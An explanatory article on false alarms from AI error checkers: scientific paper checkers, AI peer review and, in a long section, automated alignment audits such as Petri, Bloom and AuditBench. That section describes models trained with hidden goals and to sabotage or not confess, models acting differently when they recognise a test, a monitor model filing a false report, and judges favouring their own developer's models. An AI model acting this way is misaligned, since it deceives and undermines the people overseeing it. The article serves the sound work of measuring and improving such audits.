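Most of the confirmed mistakes were small. The human checkers considered 86 of them substantive, which is 27% of all the flags they examined. The model had marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the checkers agreed on 62 of those. So the model was fairly good at picking out substantive mistakes, but it rated 24 of the checkers' 86 as minor. The checkers also disagreed with one another about which mistakes were substantive.

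The gap between 83% here and 6% on SPOT has several causes. GPT-5 is a newer model than o3, and the second pass removed some false alarms. The main cause is probably that Bianchi and colleagues counted any real mistake, while SPOT counts only the listed ones. GPT-5.2's two very different scores on CR-Bench had much the same cause.

People examined 316 flags, under 3% of the roughly 11,650 that the checker produced. About 1,800 of the 2,500 papers were excluded from the sample because the model had marked none of their flags as substantive. This may not bias the result much, since most flags in the sampled papers were minor too. A bigger concern is that the people who judged the flags had built the checker. SPOT, by contrast, relies on admissions by the papers' own authors, who had a strong incentive to deny errors.

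Bianchi and colleagues also planted 90 errors in five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The two figures together give a rough estimate of how many mistakes a paper really contains:

flags × precision / recall = 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

On these numbers, the raw count of 4.66 is too low, because the checker misses more mistakes than it falsely reports. The estimate assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones. If natural ones are harder to find, the true number is even higher.

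*To Err Is Human* claims that AI papers are getting worse, based on a rise in flags per NeurIPS paper from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. These flags were not checked, and the paper gives a single precision figure for all years and venues. If precision had fallen from 83% to 54% over that period, the number of real mistakes per paper would have stayed about the same. There is no sign of such a fall, and the rise remained when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices can't be the whole explanation. Checking a few dozen flags from each year would settle the question better than either of these arguments.

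The checker also proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and people judged 157 of the fixes correct. The abstract reports that it can correct 75.8% of the identified mistakes, but that is the share of the 207 proposed fixes that were correct, and the share of all 240 mistakes is 65%.

### When a check needs an expert

Some claims about papers can be settled almost as firmly as a crash in a program. One paper in the survey stated a theorem that a certain method always gives different graphs (networks of connected points) different representations. The checker objected to a step in the proof, but a bad proof can have a true conclusion. A human reviewer then showed that the theorem was false, using a counterexample that took a mathematician to find but that anyone can verify in a minute. It consists of two graphs, each made of two unconnected points. The points start with the values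 0 and 2 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other. An update that the theorem allows changes 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 in the first graph, and 1 to 0 and 3 to 2 in the second. The method pools old and new values, so both graphs end up with 0, 1, 2 and 3.

More often, a false alarm can't be settled so definitively. In SPOT's materials science paper, o3 reported a contradiction because the paper gave 0.006 to 0.016 as the best concentration of an acid, yet every experiment used 0.2. The first number was the acid's concentration in the final mixture, and the second was its concentration before it was added. The paper never spells out the calculation that connects them. A chemist can see how the two numbers are related, but running a program would not show it.

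Checking the AI reports on the mathematics paper took rarer knowledge. Its authors had withdrawn it because of a gap in the arguments for two central theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported problems only in the one section the gap did not affect. o3 claimed that the authors had misapplied a result from the theory of modular forms. A reader had to know several areas of mathematics well enough to recognise that the paper's version was equivalent to the usual one, and so reject the claim. When the experts in these case studies remained unsure, Son and colleagues asked the papers' authors.

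Many false alarms come from errors made when software converts the PDF into text, before the model starts checking it. In one of the surveyed papers, the conversion dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong. In another, it lost the indentation in a description of an algorithm and attached an "else" to the wrong "if". Son and colleagues met the same problem in pilot tests and had every converted page corrected by a model and then checked by hand. A bot that reviews code avoids this kind of error because it works from the exact text that the computer will run. Bianchi and colleagues say that such mistakes are fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanation, so they take little time to check. False alarms caused by unusual notation take longer. One paper clearly defined Z as a list of probabilities, but the checker reported that Z couldn't be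 one, probably because other papers use that letter for something else.

Running the model accounts for only a small share of the cost. Bianchi and colleagues' checker costs less than $0.50 per paper, so the whole survey cost at most $1,250. If an expert needed half an hour for each of the 11,650 flags, checking them all would take about 5,800 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. Contrast's scan of a large application had a similar imbalance, but hiring more engineers is much easier than increasing the number of people who can judge a claim about modular forms.

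### Publishing findings in bulk

Two projects have looked for errors across the literature as a whole. The Black Spatula Project is an open volunteer effort to find out how many errors language models can detect, how serious those errors are and which prompts work best. It is named after a paper that reported alarming amounts of flame retardant in black plastic kitchen tools. The paper contained a simple calculation error, which the authors corrected only after many news reports had repeated the claim. The case is a strong argument for automated checks, because a check costing a few cents would have spared many people needless worry if it had caught the error before publication.

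According to heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, citing Nature, the volunteers had analysed about 500 papers, with a false alarm rate of around 10%. The article doesn't explain what the 10% is a share of. If one finding in ten is wrong, the tool is more precise than the GPT-5 checker. If the tool wrongly flags one sound paper in ten, its precision depends on how many papers have serious errors. Suppose 2% do, and the tool finds 60% of those. In 1,000 papers, it would find 12 of the 20 flawed ones and wrongly flag 98 of the 980 sound ones, a precision of 11%.

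The second project, YesNoError, went much faster. It analysed more than 37,000 papers in its first two months and listed those with suspected errors on its website, although people had yet to check most of them. At the rates in the example just given, a tool run on 37,000 papers would wrongly flag more than 3,600. That number is only an illustration, because heise online gives no false alarm rate for YesNoError.

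A false bug report normally just takes up some of a maintainer's time until it is closed. A false report about a paper suggests that its authors did careless or dishonest work. Colleagues, employers and funders may see the report and are unlikely to check the mathematics themselves. The authors can reply, but they first have to notice the listing and do the checking that the list's publisher skipped. heise online mentions no complaints from wrongly listed authors, but most of the list was unchecked, so it would have been hard to identify them.

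This damage is the further harm H in the break-even rule from the first section. Suppose, using invented amounts, that an expert's check costs $100 and a correct finding is worth $1,000. If the finding goes privately to the paper's author, a false one only wastes the time spent checking it, so any finding with more than a 10% chance of being right is worth sending. If publishing a false finding does $5,000 of harm, a finding needs an 85% chance of being right to be worth publishing. With these amounts, a checker with 83% precision would be very useful to an author before submission, but not quite precise enough for its findings to be published unchecked.

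Researchers have handled this risk in different ways. SPOT names only papers whose authors had already admitted the error. Bianchi and colleagues paraphrased the examples in their paper and gave only the venue, year and topic. YesNoError published its list and left verification for later, which is the riskiest order for the authors.

Both projects need experts to verify their findings. Black Spatula asks volunteers to sign up with their field of expertise, and its founder, Steve Newman, told Nature that finding experts was the biggest bottleneck. YesNoError planned to pay them through ResearchHub, a research platform that rewards reviewing with its own cryptocurrency. Curl's bounty paid people for finding flaws and attracted reports of flaws that didn't exist. Paying for verification avoids that problem, but people paid per verdict have a reason to rush, and these claims take time to judge.

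### Advice that only the reviewer sees

Conferences have used AI more cautiously, to advise peer reviewers, the researchers who assess papers before publication. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had a model comment on the human reviews instead of the papers (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). It flagged unprofessional remarks and vague criticisms that needed specifics, and identified where the paper already answered a reviewer's question. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs saw the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

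The system used five instances of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two wrote comments independently, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth put the rest into a standard form. The feedback then had to pass four automatic tests, also run by language models, which checked whether it made a constructive suggestion, addressed the reviewer, added something to what the reviewer had written and followed the required format. If a set of comments failed, the system made only one more attempt.

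The tests blocked the feedback for 829 reviews, fewer than 4% of those selected. None of the four tests checked whether a comment was true, so a mistaken comment could pass them all if it was polite and well formatted. Accuracy depended on the fourth model and on a rule that the system could tell a reviewer they had misread the paper only if it was certain and could quote the passage. It therefore rarely made such comments. Like OpenAI with its code reviewer, Thakkar and colleagues accepted lower recall to avoid false alarms, in this case on the one type of comment that could be plainly wrong.

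The randomised experiment made about half of some 45,000 reviews eligible for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Unlike OpenAI's action rate, this comparison shows how many people would have made changes anyway. The feedback seems to have prompted revisions to about 17 in every 100 reviews that received it.

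Reviewers adopted 12,222 of nearly 70,000 suggestions, or about 18%, according to a language model's estimate. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, but Thakkar and colleagues had picked these cases from reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions they received. Papers in the two groups had similar acceptance rates. The experiment shows that private advice can improve how reviews are written. It doesn't show how many of the suggestions were mistaken, or whether reviewers adopted any of the mistaken ones.

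### An AI review for every paper

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in the AAAI-26 conference's main review received one clearly labelled AI review beside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test calculations and search the web for related work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under $1 each.

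Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. They rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and the table gives the difference between the average ratings of AI and human reviews.

| Statement about the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors in the paper | 0.67 higher |
| Raises points not considered before | 0.61 higher |
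| Overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Contains technical errors itself | 0.22 worse |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Respondents thought the AI reviews found more errors but also made more errors themselves, as CriticGPT's longer critiques did. In written comments, they complained about nitpicking, excessive length, and misread equations and tables. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

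The 575 questionnaires that authors returned about AI reviews cover at most one paper in forty and give only the opinions of people who chose to answer. An author whose paper had a hidden flaw might also be the least likely to agree that a criticism was correct. Nobody checked each criticism in a sample of the reviews, so the reviews' precision is unknown.

Biswas and colleagues measured recall by having a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. Their system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The stage devoted to errors about a paper's significance found 53% of those planted, but only 45% made it into the final review. Editing removed some correct findings, as did the validation stage of Microsoft's MDASH.

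Other tests with planted errors have given similar results. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an early experiment by Liu and Shah in which models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. The GPT-5 checker found 60% of planted errors. In contrast, o3 found only about a fifth of the errors that authors had made and later admitted. These tests used different models, but planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, so a recall of 64% shouldn't be taken as the share of serious mistakes that an AI review would catch.

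A false criticism could do more harm at AAAI than at ICLR, because the people who decided on each AAAI paper could read the criticism. Among the committee members who answered the survey, 14% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, but the survey didn't establish whether the points that persuaded them were correct. Authors were best placed to refute a mistaken point, but they could respond only if their paper reached the second phase of review. If a false finding contributed to a paper's rejection in the first phase, its authors learned of the finding at the same time as the rejection.

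## AI auditors of AI models: when the flag itself is wrong

Before releasing a language model, developers test whether it will lie to users, help with crimes or work against its owner. Nobody can read enough of the model's output to find out, so other models do most of the testing. This is called an automated alignment audit, where alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend. Unlike a code reviewer or a paper checker, which examines an existing text, an auditor has to create its own evidence by putting the model in a situation where it might misbehave. A flag can therefore be wrong because the model judging the test misread what happened, or because the situation provoked behavior that would never occur in real use.

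### How an automated audit runs

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free auditing tool of that name, which works in four steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario. In one, a hospital's files reveal that managers shut down AI systems that recommend expensive treatments, and the AI has the means to disable the monitoring.
2. A model called the auditor plays the user, invents the files and tool results, and talks to the target, which is the model under test. It can rewind the conversation and try something else.
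3. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output) quotes the important passages and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user.
4. People read the transcripts with the most interesting scores.

Petri's first release came with 111 seed instructions and results for 14 models. Anthropic has used the tool in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

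Petri explores what a model might do. Its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures one known behaviour by generating many scenarios about it and reporting the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10.

### Finding a planted fault

To measure recall, researchers train faults into a model and check whether the auditor finds them. Anthropic did this in July 2025 with the three agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One agent investigates a model with a hidden goal, one builds a test for a behaviour a researcher names, and one holds hundreds of conversations looking for anything worrying.

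Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Anthropic also tested its release procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two that were not (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*).

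| Test | What the auditor had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, single agent | One hidden goal | Found in 13% of runs |
| Investigator, many agents combined | The same goal | Found in 42% of runs |
| Agent holding many conversations | 10 planted behaviours | 7 found |
| AuditBench, ordinary conversation only | One of 14 behaviours | Found in 35.5% of runs |
| AuditBench, best extra tool | One of 14 behaviours | Found in 58.0% of runs |
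| Release audit, agent alone | 3 saboteurs | 1 found |
| Release audit, agent and a person | 3 saboteurs | 3 found |

For comparison, three of four human teams had uncovered the hidden goal in the first two rows.

On AuditBench, the agent's success at finding a planted behaviour depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs when the models had learned it from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs when the models had learned the behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these a real, unplanned fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues think narrow training of this kind may leave traces that make planted faults easier to find.

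### Accusing a sound model

These tests are much less informative about false accusations. AuditBench has no clean models. The agent also makes ten predictions about each model and succeeds if any one of them describes the planted behaviour, so nine wrong accusations don't lower its score. If exactly one prediction is right in each successful run, the best tool's 58% success rate corresponds to a precision of about 6%. The true precision may be higher, because the original model had its own quirks and some of the other predictions may describe those. Papers with unlisted errors caused the same problem.

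The agent that builds tests did have to handle clean models, and in 88% of runs its test correctly separated models with the planted behaviour from models without it. That figure doesn't distinguish missed faults from false alarms, and the agent knew which behaviour to look for.

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten quirks by comparing models instructed to show them with ordinary models. Bloom scored nine of the quirks clearly higher in the instructed models. The exception was self-promotion, which it reported at similar rates in the instructed model and the ordinary one. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model did promote itself that much, so Bloom's report was accurate, although it had looked like a false alarm.

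In the release audit, the human auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three sabotaged models and below 50% for both benign ones. Coin tosses would classify all five correctly only one time in 32, so the result is evidence of skill. But two benign models are too few to establish a low rate of false accusations. An auditor that wrongly accused 75% of benign models would still clear both about 6% of the time.

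### How far judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean both ranked the transcripts in the same order), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved both models' results.

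A high correlation with human scores doesn't guarantee a low false alarm rate. If a judge added two points to every human score below 9, the ranking would hardly change, but every 5 would become a 7 and count as misconduct. Opus and the human scorers agreed most on very low and very high scores, and some of their large disagreements were about borderline behaviour. Forty transcripts are also too few to measure a small error rate. Even if all 40 had been free of misconduct and the judge had flagged none, its false positive rate could still be as high as 7%.

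An AI judge may score the same transcript differently the second time. When Petri's judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets was typically 0.75 to 0.85. In Bloom's tests, Claude models almost never changed their scores on a second reading, while GPT-5 often did. A judge can make the same mistake every time, so repeating the judgment doesn't replace comparing it with a person's.

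### What a small percentage contains

An audit often ends in a sentence such as "the model deceived the user in 3% of conversations". How much of that 3% is real depends on two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of transcripts with real misconduct that it flags, which is recall under another name. Specificity is the share of sound transcripts that it leaves alone, or one minus the false positive rate. The flagged rate is then

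flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Take a judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity:

| True rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 17% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 68% |
| 20% | 17.6% | 91% |

With this judge, a model that never deceives anyone still has a flagged rate of 2%. If a developer halves the true rate of deception from 1% to 0.5%, the flagged rate falls only from 2.8% to 2.4%, and the developer might conclude that the work achieved little. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the true rate at which false alarms and missed cases cancel out, which is about 9% for this judge. The flagged rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

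### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

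The top of the fraction removes the false alarms that a completely sound model would produce. The bottom scales the rest up for missed cases and allows for the fact that a transcript with real misconduct can't also be a false alarm. With 3% flagged and the same judge as before,

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 ≈ 1.3%

In 10,000 transcripts, the judge would raise 300 flags, of which about 103 would be real and 197 false. It would also miss about 26 real cases.

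The estimated share of conversations in which the model misbehaves depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. A sensitivity of 60% would raise the estimate to 1.7%. A specificity of 99% would raise it to 2.5%, while a specificity of 97% would reduce it to zero, because false alarms alone would account for all the flags.

### How many labels it takes

To estimate the judge's specificity and sensitivity, people have to label a set of transcripts that it has also scored. The sound transcripts give its specificity, and those with real misconduct give its sensitivity. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the labelled set and the main set. The table applies this interval to the example, assuming 10,000 scored transcripts and labels that show exactly 98% specificity and 80% sensitivity.

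| Sound transcripts labelled | Transcripts with misconduct labelled | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 to 4.2% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 to 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 to 2.4% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.6 to 2.0% |

With 200 labels, the corrected estimate is consistent with both a harmless model and one that deceives more often than the raw 3%. Labelling more transcripts that contain misconduct doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the false alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten transcripts of each kind first, then using the results to divide the remaining effort. For a rare behaviour, nearly all of that effort should go to transcripts without misconduct.

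When flags are few, people can read all 300 flagged transcripts and count the real cases, so they don't need to know the specificity. If they find 103, dividing by a sensitivity of 80%, measured on 100 known cases, gives the same 1.3%. The interval is roughly 1.0 to 1.6%, narrower than with 5,000 labelled sound transcripts, and the method takes 400 readings instead of 5,100. It assumes that the readers judge correctly and that the known cases are as hard to spot as the ones in the audit.

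*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals, applied the correction to a classifier that decided whether comments from two different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the classifier had a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. Whenever it marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the study set the corrected rate to zero. Otherwise the estimate would be negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains for medical tests. The 3.2% comes from only three mistakes in 94 pairs, so the real error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, and a corrected rate of zero doesn't show that no pairs are similar. The study included this uncertainty in its intervals by redrawing the papers and the classifier's error rates 10,000 times.

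### When correcting makes things worse

The denominator of the correction is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the inputs when the judge is weak. Two-thirds of the example judge's flags were false even though its J was a respectable 0.78.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. Suppose two models each deceive users in 1.3% of conversations, but the judge's specificity is 98% on the first and 97% on the second, perhaps because the second writes more dramatically. The judge flags 4.0% of the second model's transcripts. Correcting that rate with the error rates measured on the first model gives 2.5%, so the second model appears nearly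 twice as deceptive as the first.

Fiedler found a worse case in real data, where two models answered biology questions and the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. When a judge's J differs this much between models, applying the same correction to both can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model is better, as it did in one of Fiedler's comparisons. In his simulations, a large enough difference made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one. He recommends measuring and reporting J separately for each model.

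Petri's results suggest that AI judges in audits can favor models from their own company. GPT-5, acting as judge, rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, though it agreed with them more closely about other companies' models. For the published comparison, Anthropic averaged over five auditors and five judges from three companies, which reduces such a bias but doesn't remove it.

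Lee and colleagues stress that the correction still works if misconduct is much more common in the labelled set than in the audit. Researchers can therefore label transcripts from models with planted faults, where misconduct is plentiful. But the judge must make mistakes at the same rate on planted and natural misconduct, and Fiedler's results are a reason to check whether it does.

A judge that misses most faults causes the opposite problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge's recall was about 20%. In the study's illustration, a flagged rate of 10% would then mean a true rate between 29% and 56%. The judge flagged nothing in one set of transcripts, but it may have missed faults of a kind it cannot detect. The study concludes that a flagged rate of 0% from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people also check.

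Even a perfectly corrected rate describes only the scenarios in the audit. If a researcher adds 100 seed instructions that tempt the target to lie, the measured rate of lying goes up even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic therefore says Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms and recommends them for comparing models.

### Role play, staged scenes and false confessions

Some false alarms in audits have no equivalent in code review, because a judge can describe a transcript accurately even when the transcript is misleading about the model.

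Petri placed models inside fictional companies and let them discover wrongdoing in the files. Some models reported the company to outsiders, which Anthropic considers inappropriate for current systems because they often misunderstand their situation. The researchers then made the "wrongdoing" harmless. In one version, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean, and its documents described this as safe but mentioned keeping it "under wraps". Models still sometimes tried to report it, though less often. Anthropic takes this as support for the idea that the models were partly acting out a role in what they perceived as a story. If so, a high score for whistleblowing is weaker evidence of what a model would do in a real office. But role play isn't a complete defence, because a model that can't tell fiction from reality could still report a real company.

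Auditors also run test scenarios badly. Early versions of Petri's auditor pestered the target model until it gave in, or asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should be told. A target that then contacts the authorities may only be following the auditor's hint. As the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts.

Unrealistic test scenarios can also hide faults. A target that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and small errors, such as messages dated 2024 sent to a newer model, can reveal the test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) improved the seed instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible actions back to the auditor for rewriting. With both changes, Claude models' outputs mentioned being tested much less often, with a median drop of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative.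 After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that some models had probably just missed the opportunity to act, which now appeared later and among routine material, so a lower score can mean that the opportunity was harder to notice.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a more realistic version of Petri, in which the target works as a coding agent inside an AI company. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* describes a later add-on, Dish, that imitates real-world use of a model.

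AuditBench tested one tool that alters the target model's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigating agent then spent its time on those. The agent found the planted behaviour in 22.3% of runs with this tool, compared with 35.5% when it could only hold ordinary conversations.

### Mistake, nitpick or misconduct?

Treutlein and colleagues used two automatic graders on the models' work. One looked for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, and it found some even in the benign models' work, because those models also make mistakes. The other counted only clear signs, such as destruction that no mistake could explain or an open statement of intent. This strict definition excluded most of the suspicious behaviour, so the grader never flagged the benign models. But on one set of ordinary coding tasks, it found clear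 sabotage in under 1% of the responses from the saboteurs that had learned to act subtly.

Petri's broadest category, "misaligned behavior", covers anything that might be concerning, and Anthropic expects reasonable people to disagree about it. Despite explicit instructions not to, judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, apparently because it contained something else worth pointing out. The researchers added categories such as "disappointing behavior" so the judge could record such things elsewhere. They believe this sometimes helped but haven't measured it. Requiring the judge to quote the transcript before summarising it reduced invented details.

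### What the human reader adds

The release audit used Petri with the settings Anthropic uses before a real release, which generate about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seed instructions. For the two subtler saboteurs, the judge nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the sabotage was missing from the summary report and the average scores were similar to those of the benign models.

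Rare sabotage barely changes a model's average score. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1 points. The benign models in this test also misbehaved erratically, which made the saboteurs even harder to distinguish. Flagging every model that scored worse than the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have caught all three saboteurs, but it would also have flagged both benign models.

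The human auditor, Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours. Reading all 2,100 transcripts at five minutes each would have taken 175 hours, so he read some of the highest-scoring ones. Many of the decisive examples had high scores for bizarre behaviour. He also found a transcript in which one of the benign models, working as a monitor, had filed a clearly false report. He looked for more such cases, couldn't confirm any clear sabotage, and kept his estimate of the chance that the model was a saboteur below 50%. An automatic rule that treated one serious flag as proof would have wrongly classified this model as a saboteur.

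Nobody had trained the three saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so in that respect they were easy cases. The test shows that a person can recover findings that an automatic summary leaves out, but it doesn't show that a person would notice careful deception.

### Whether to accept more false alarms

The case for high recall is stronger here than for comments on pull requests. Anthropic uses its current models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other AI systems, so a sabotaging model that passed the audit could damage its successors. By the break-even rule, a fault that serious is worth investigating even if it is very unlikely to be real.

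A judge with 98% specificity would raise about 42 false flags on 2,100 sound transcripts. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about seven hours, which costs little compared with training a model. The company that runs the audit also pays for the checking, unlike the people who sent reports to curl, so it has a reason to keep the number of flags manageable.

But noise can also lower recall. When the AuditBench agent could read summaries of Petri transcripts, it questioned the target about a third as often as before. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised by itself. It found the planted behaviour in 30.9% of runs, slightly less often than with no extra tool. The summaries did help with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17.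 Noisy leads are therefore useful to an investigator with time to follow them and still look elsewhere, but this agent had a fixed budget.

False accusations also do more harm when they concern a whole model. A company might delay a release or retrain a model to remove a fault the model never had. Since Petri is free, anyone can skip reading the transcripts and publish a chart that makes a competitor's model look deceptive. Anthropic says Petri isn't primarily a benchmark and can't replace careful human review.

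It therefore makes sense to require little evidence before reading a transcript and much more before accusing a model. A sound model is expected to produce 42 false flags, so the number of flags alone proves little, but a single transcript of deliberate sabotage that people have confirmed can justify stopping a release. An auditor can also rerun the same scenario and use Bloom to test variations of it. Failure to reproduce the behavior is only weak evidence that the flag was false, because a model that misbehaves in one run out of ten will show nothing in five repeats 59% of the time.

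## What people do when most alarms are false

Some false findings get past even a good filter and reach a person. After many false alarms, people may ignore the next alarm or put off answering it even when it is true, which is called alarm fatigue. They may also believe a false alarm and act on it. Automation researchers call neglect of an aid disuse and over-reliance on it misuse, as Schuler (2024) explains in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*. Stenberg has described the mental toll of bad reports, but most measurements come from older kinds of alarm, in code analysers, hospitals and air traffic control.

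### Programmers who stop reading

Coverity began selling a conventional code analyser in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), by the company's developers, reports that when more than about 30% of the tool's warnings were false, people ignored it and real bugs got lost among the false warnings. Users who distrusted the tool then dismissed complicated but real bugs as false, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep the false share below 20% for its established checks, and usually accepted missing some real bugs to do so.

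The 30% is a rule of thumb from dealing with customers. The order of the reports matters too, because people tended to dismiss the tool if the first three or so were false. With 80% precision, the first three reports would all be false less than 1% of the time. That would happen one time in eight at 50% precision and nearly two times in three at 13.9%, the precision of the noisy reviewer in the first section.

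Users also called true reports false because they didn't understand them. One programmer insisted that the C standard allowed a program to write one place past the end of an array, which corrupts memory. Coverity could find concurrency errors (bugs in how parts of a program interact when they run at the same time), but for years it left out those checks because many users couldn't follow the explanation. Guo and Engler quote a developer who skipped some Coverity reports because they looked false or too hard to diagnose.

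Precision also falls as developers work through a list of warnings, because they fix the real defects and leave the false reports. Reid (2020), in *False positives over time*, credits this observation to Andy Chou, one of Coverity's founders. If 80 of 100 warnings are real and developers fix 60 of those, the next reader finds 20 real warnings and 20 false ones. Coverity therefore stored each verdict and reapplied it when the same warning came up again. It also avoided randomness in its analysis, because users wanted the same results every time. Reapplying verdicts is harder with a language model, because it may word the same false alarm differently on the next run, and somebody then has to dismiss it again.

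### Google's ten per cent

Google tried three times to make an analyser called FindBugs part of its programmers' routine, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018). The first attempt put the results on a separate web page, which few people looked at. The second was a company-wide effort in May 2009, in which engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not worth fixing. The third attempt posted warnings as comments in code review. Google dropped it in 2011, partly because programmers had lost confidence in it.

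Google judges warnings from its later system, Tricorder, by what programmers do with them. An "effective false positive" is any warning after which the programmer takes no positive action. This includes true warnings that nobody understands, but excludes mistaken ones that lead someone to tidy the code. Google allows up to 10% effective false positives for warnings in code review, and none for checks that stop a program from compiling.

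By this definition, 47% of the comments from OpenAI's code reviewer were effective false positives, and so were at least 81% of those from the bots in the study that Chowdhury and colleagues cite. Programmers now have to put up with several times the rate of effective false positives that Google considered acceptable. The comparison is a little unfair to AI reviewers, because Google's checks are mostly simple and often come with a fix that the author can apply with a click.

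The Tricorder team enforces its limit through two buttons, "Please fix" and "Not useful". If the share of "Not useful" clicks for an analyser goes above 10%, the team switches the analyser off until its developers improve it. In January 2018 there were about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day and more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks. But someone who has stopped reading the warnings clicks neither button, so alarm fatigue may not show up in the counts.

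Better wording sometimes reduced complaints without any change in accuracy. One check warned that a function had received too many arguments, and about once a week somebody reported the warning as wrong, though it was always right. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and the programmers had used others. The complaints stopped once the message explained this.

### Alarms at the bedside

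Hospital monitors produce false alarms on a much larger scale. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. Monitors on 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

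Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. Brushing one's teeth can set off a false alarm. Even true alarms often needed no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

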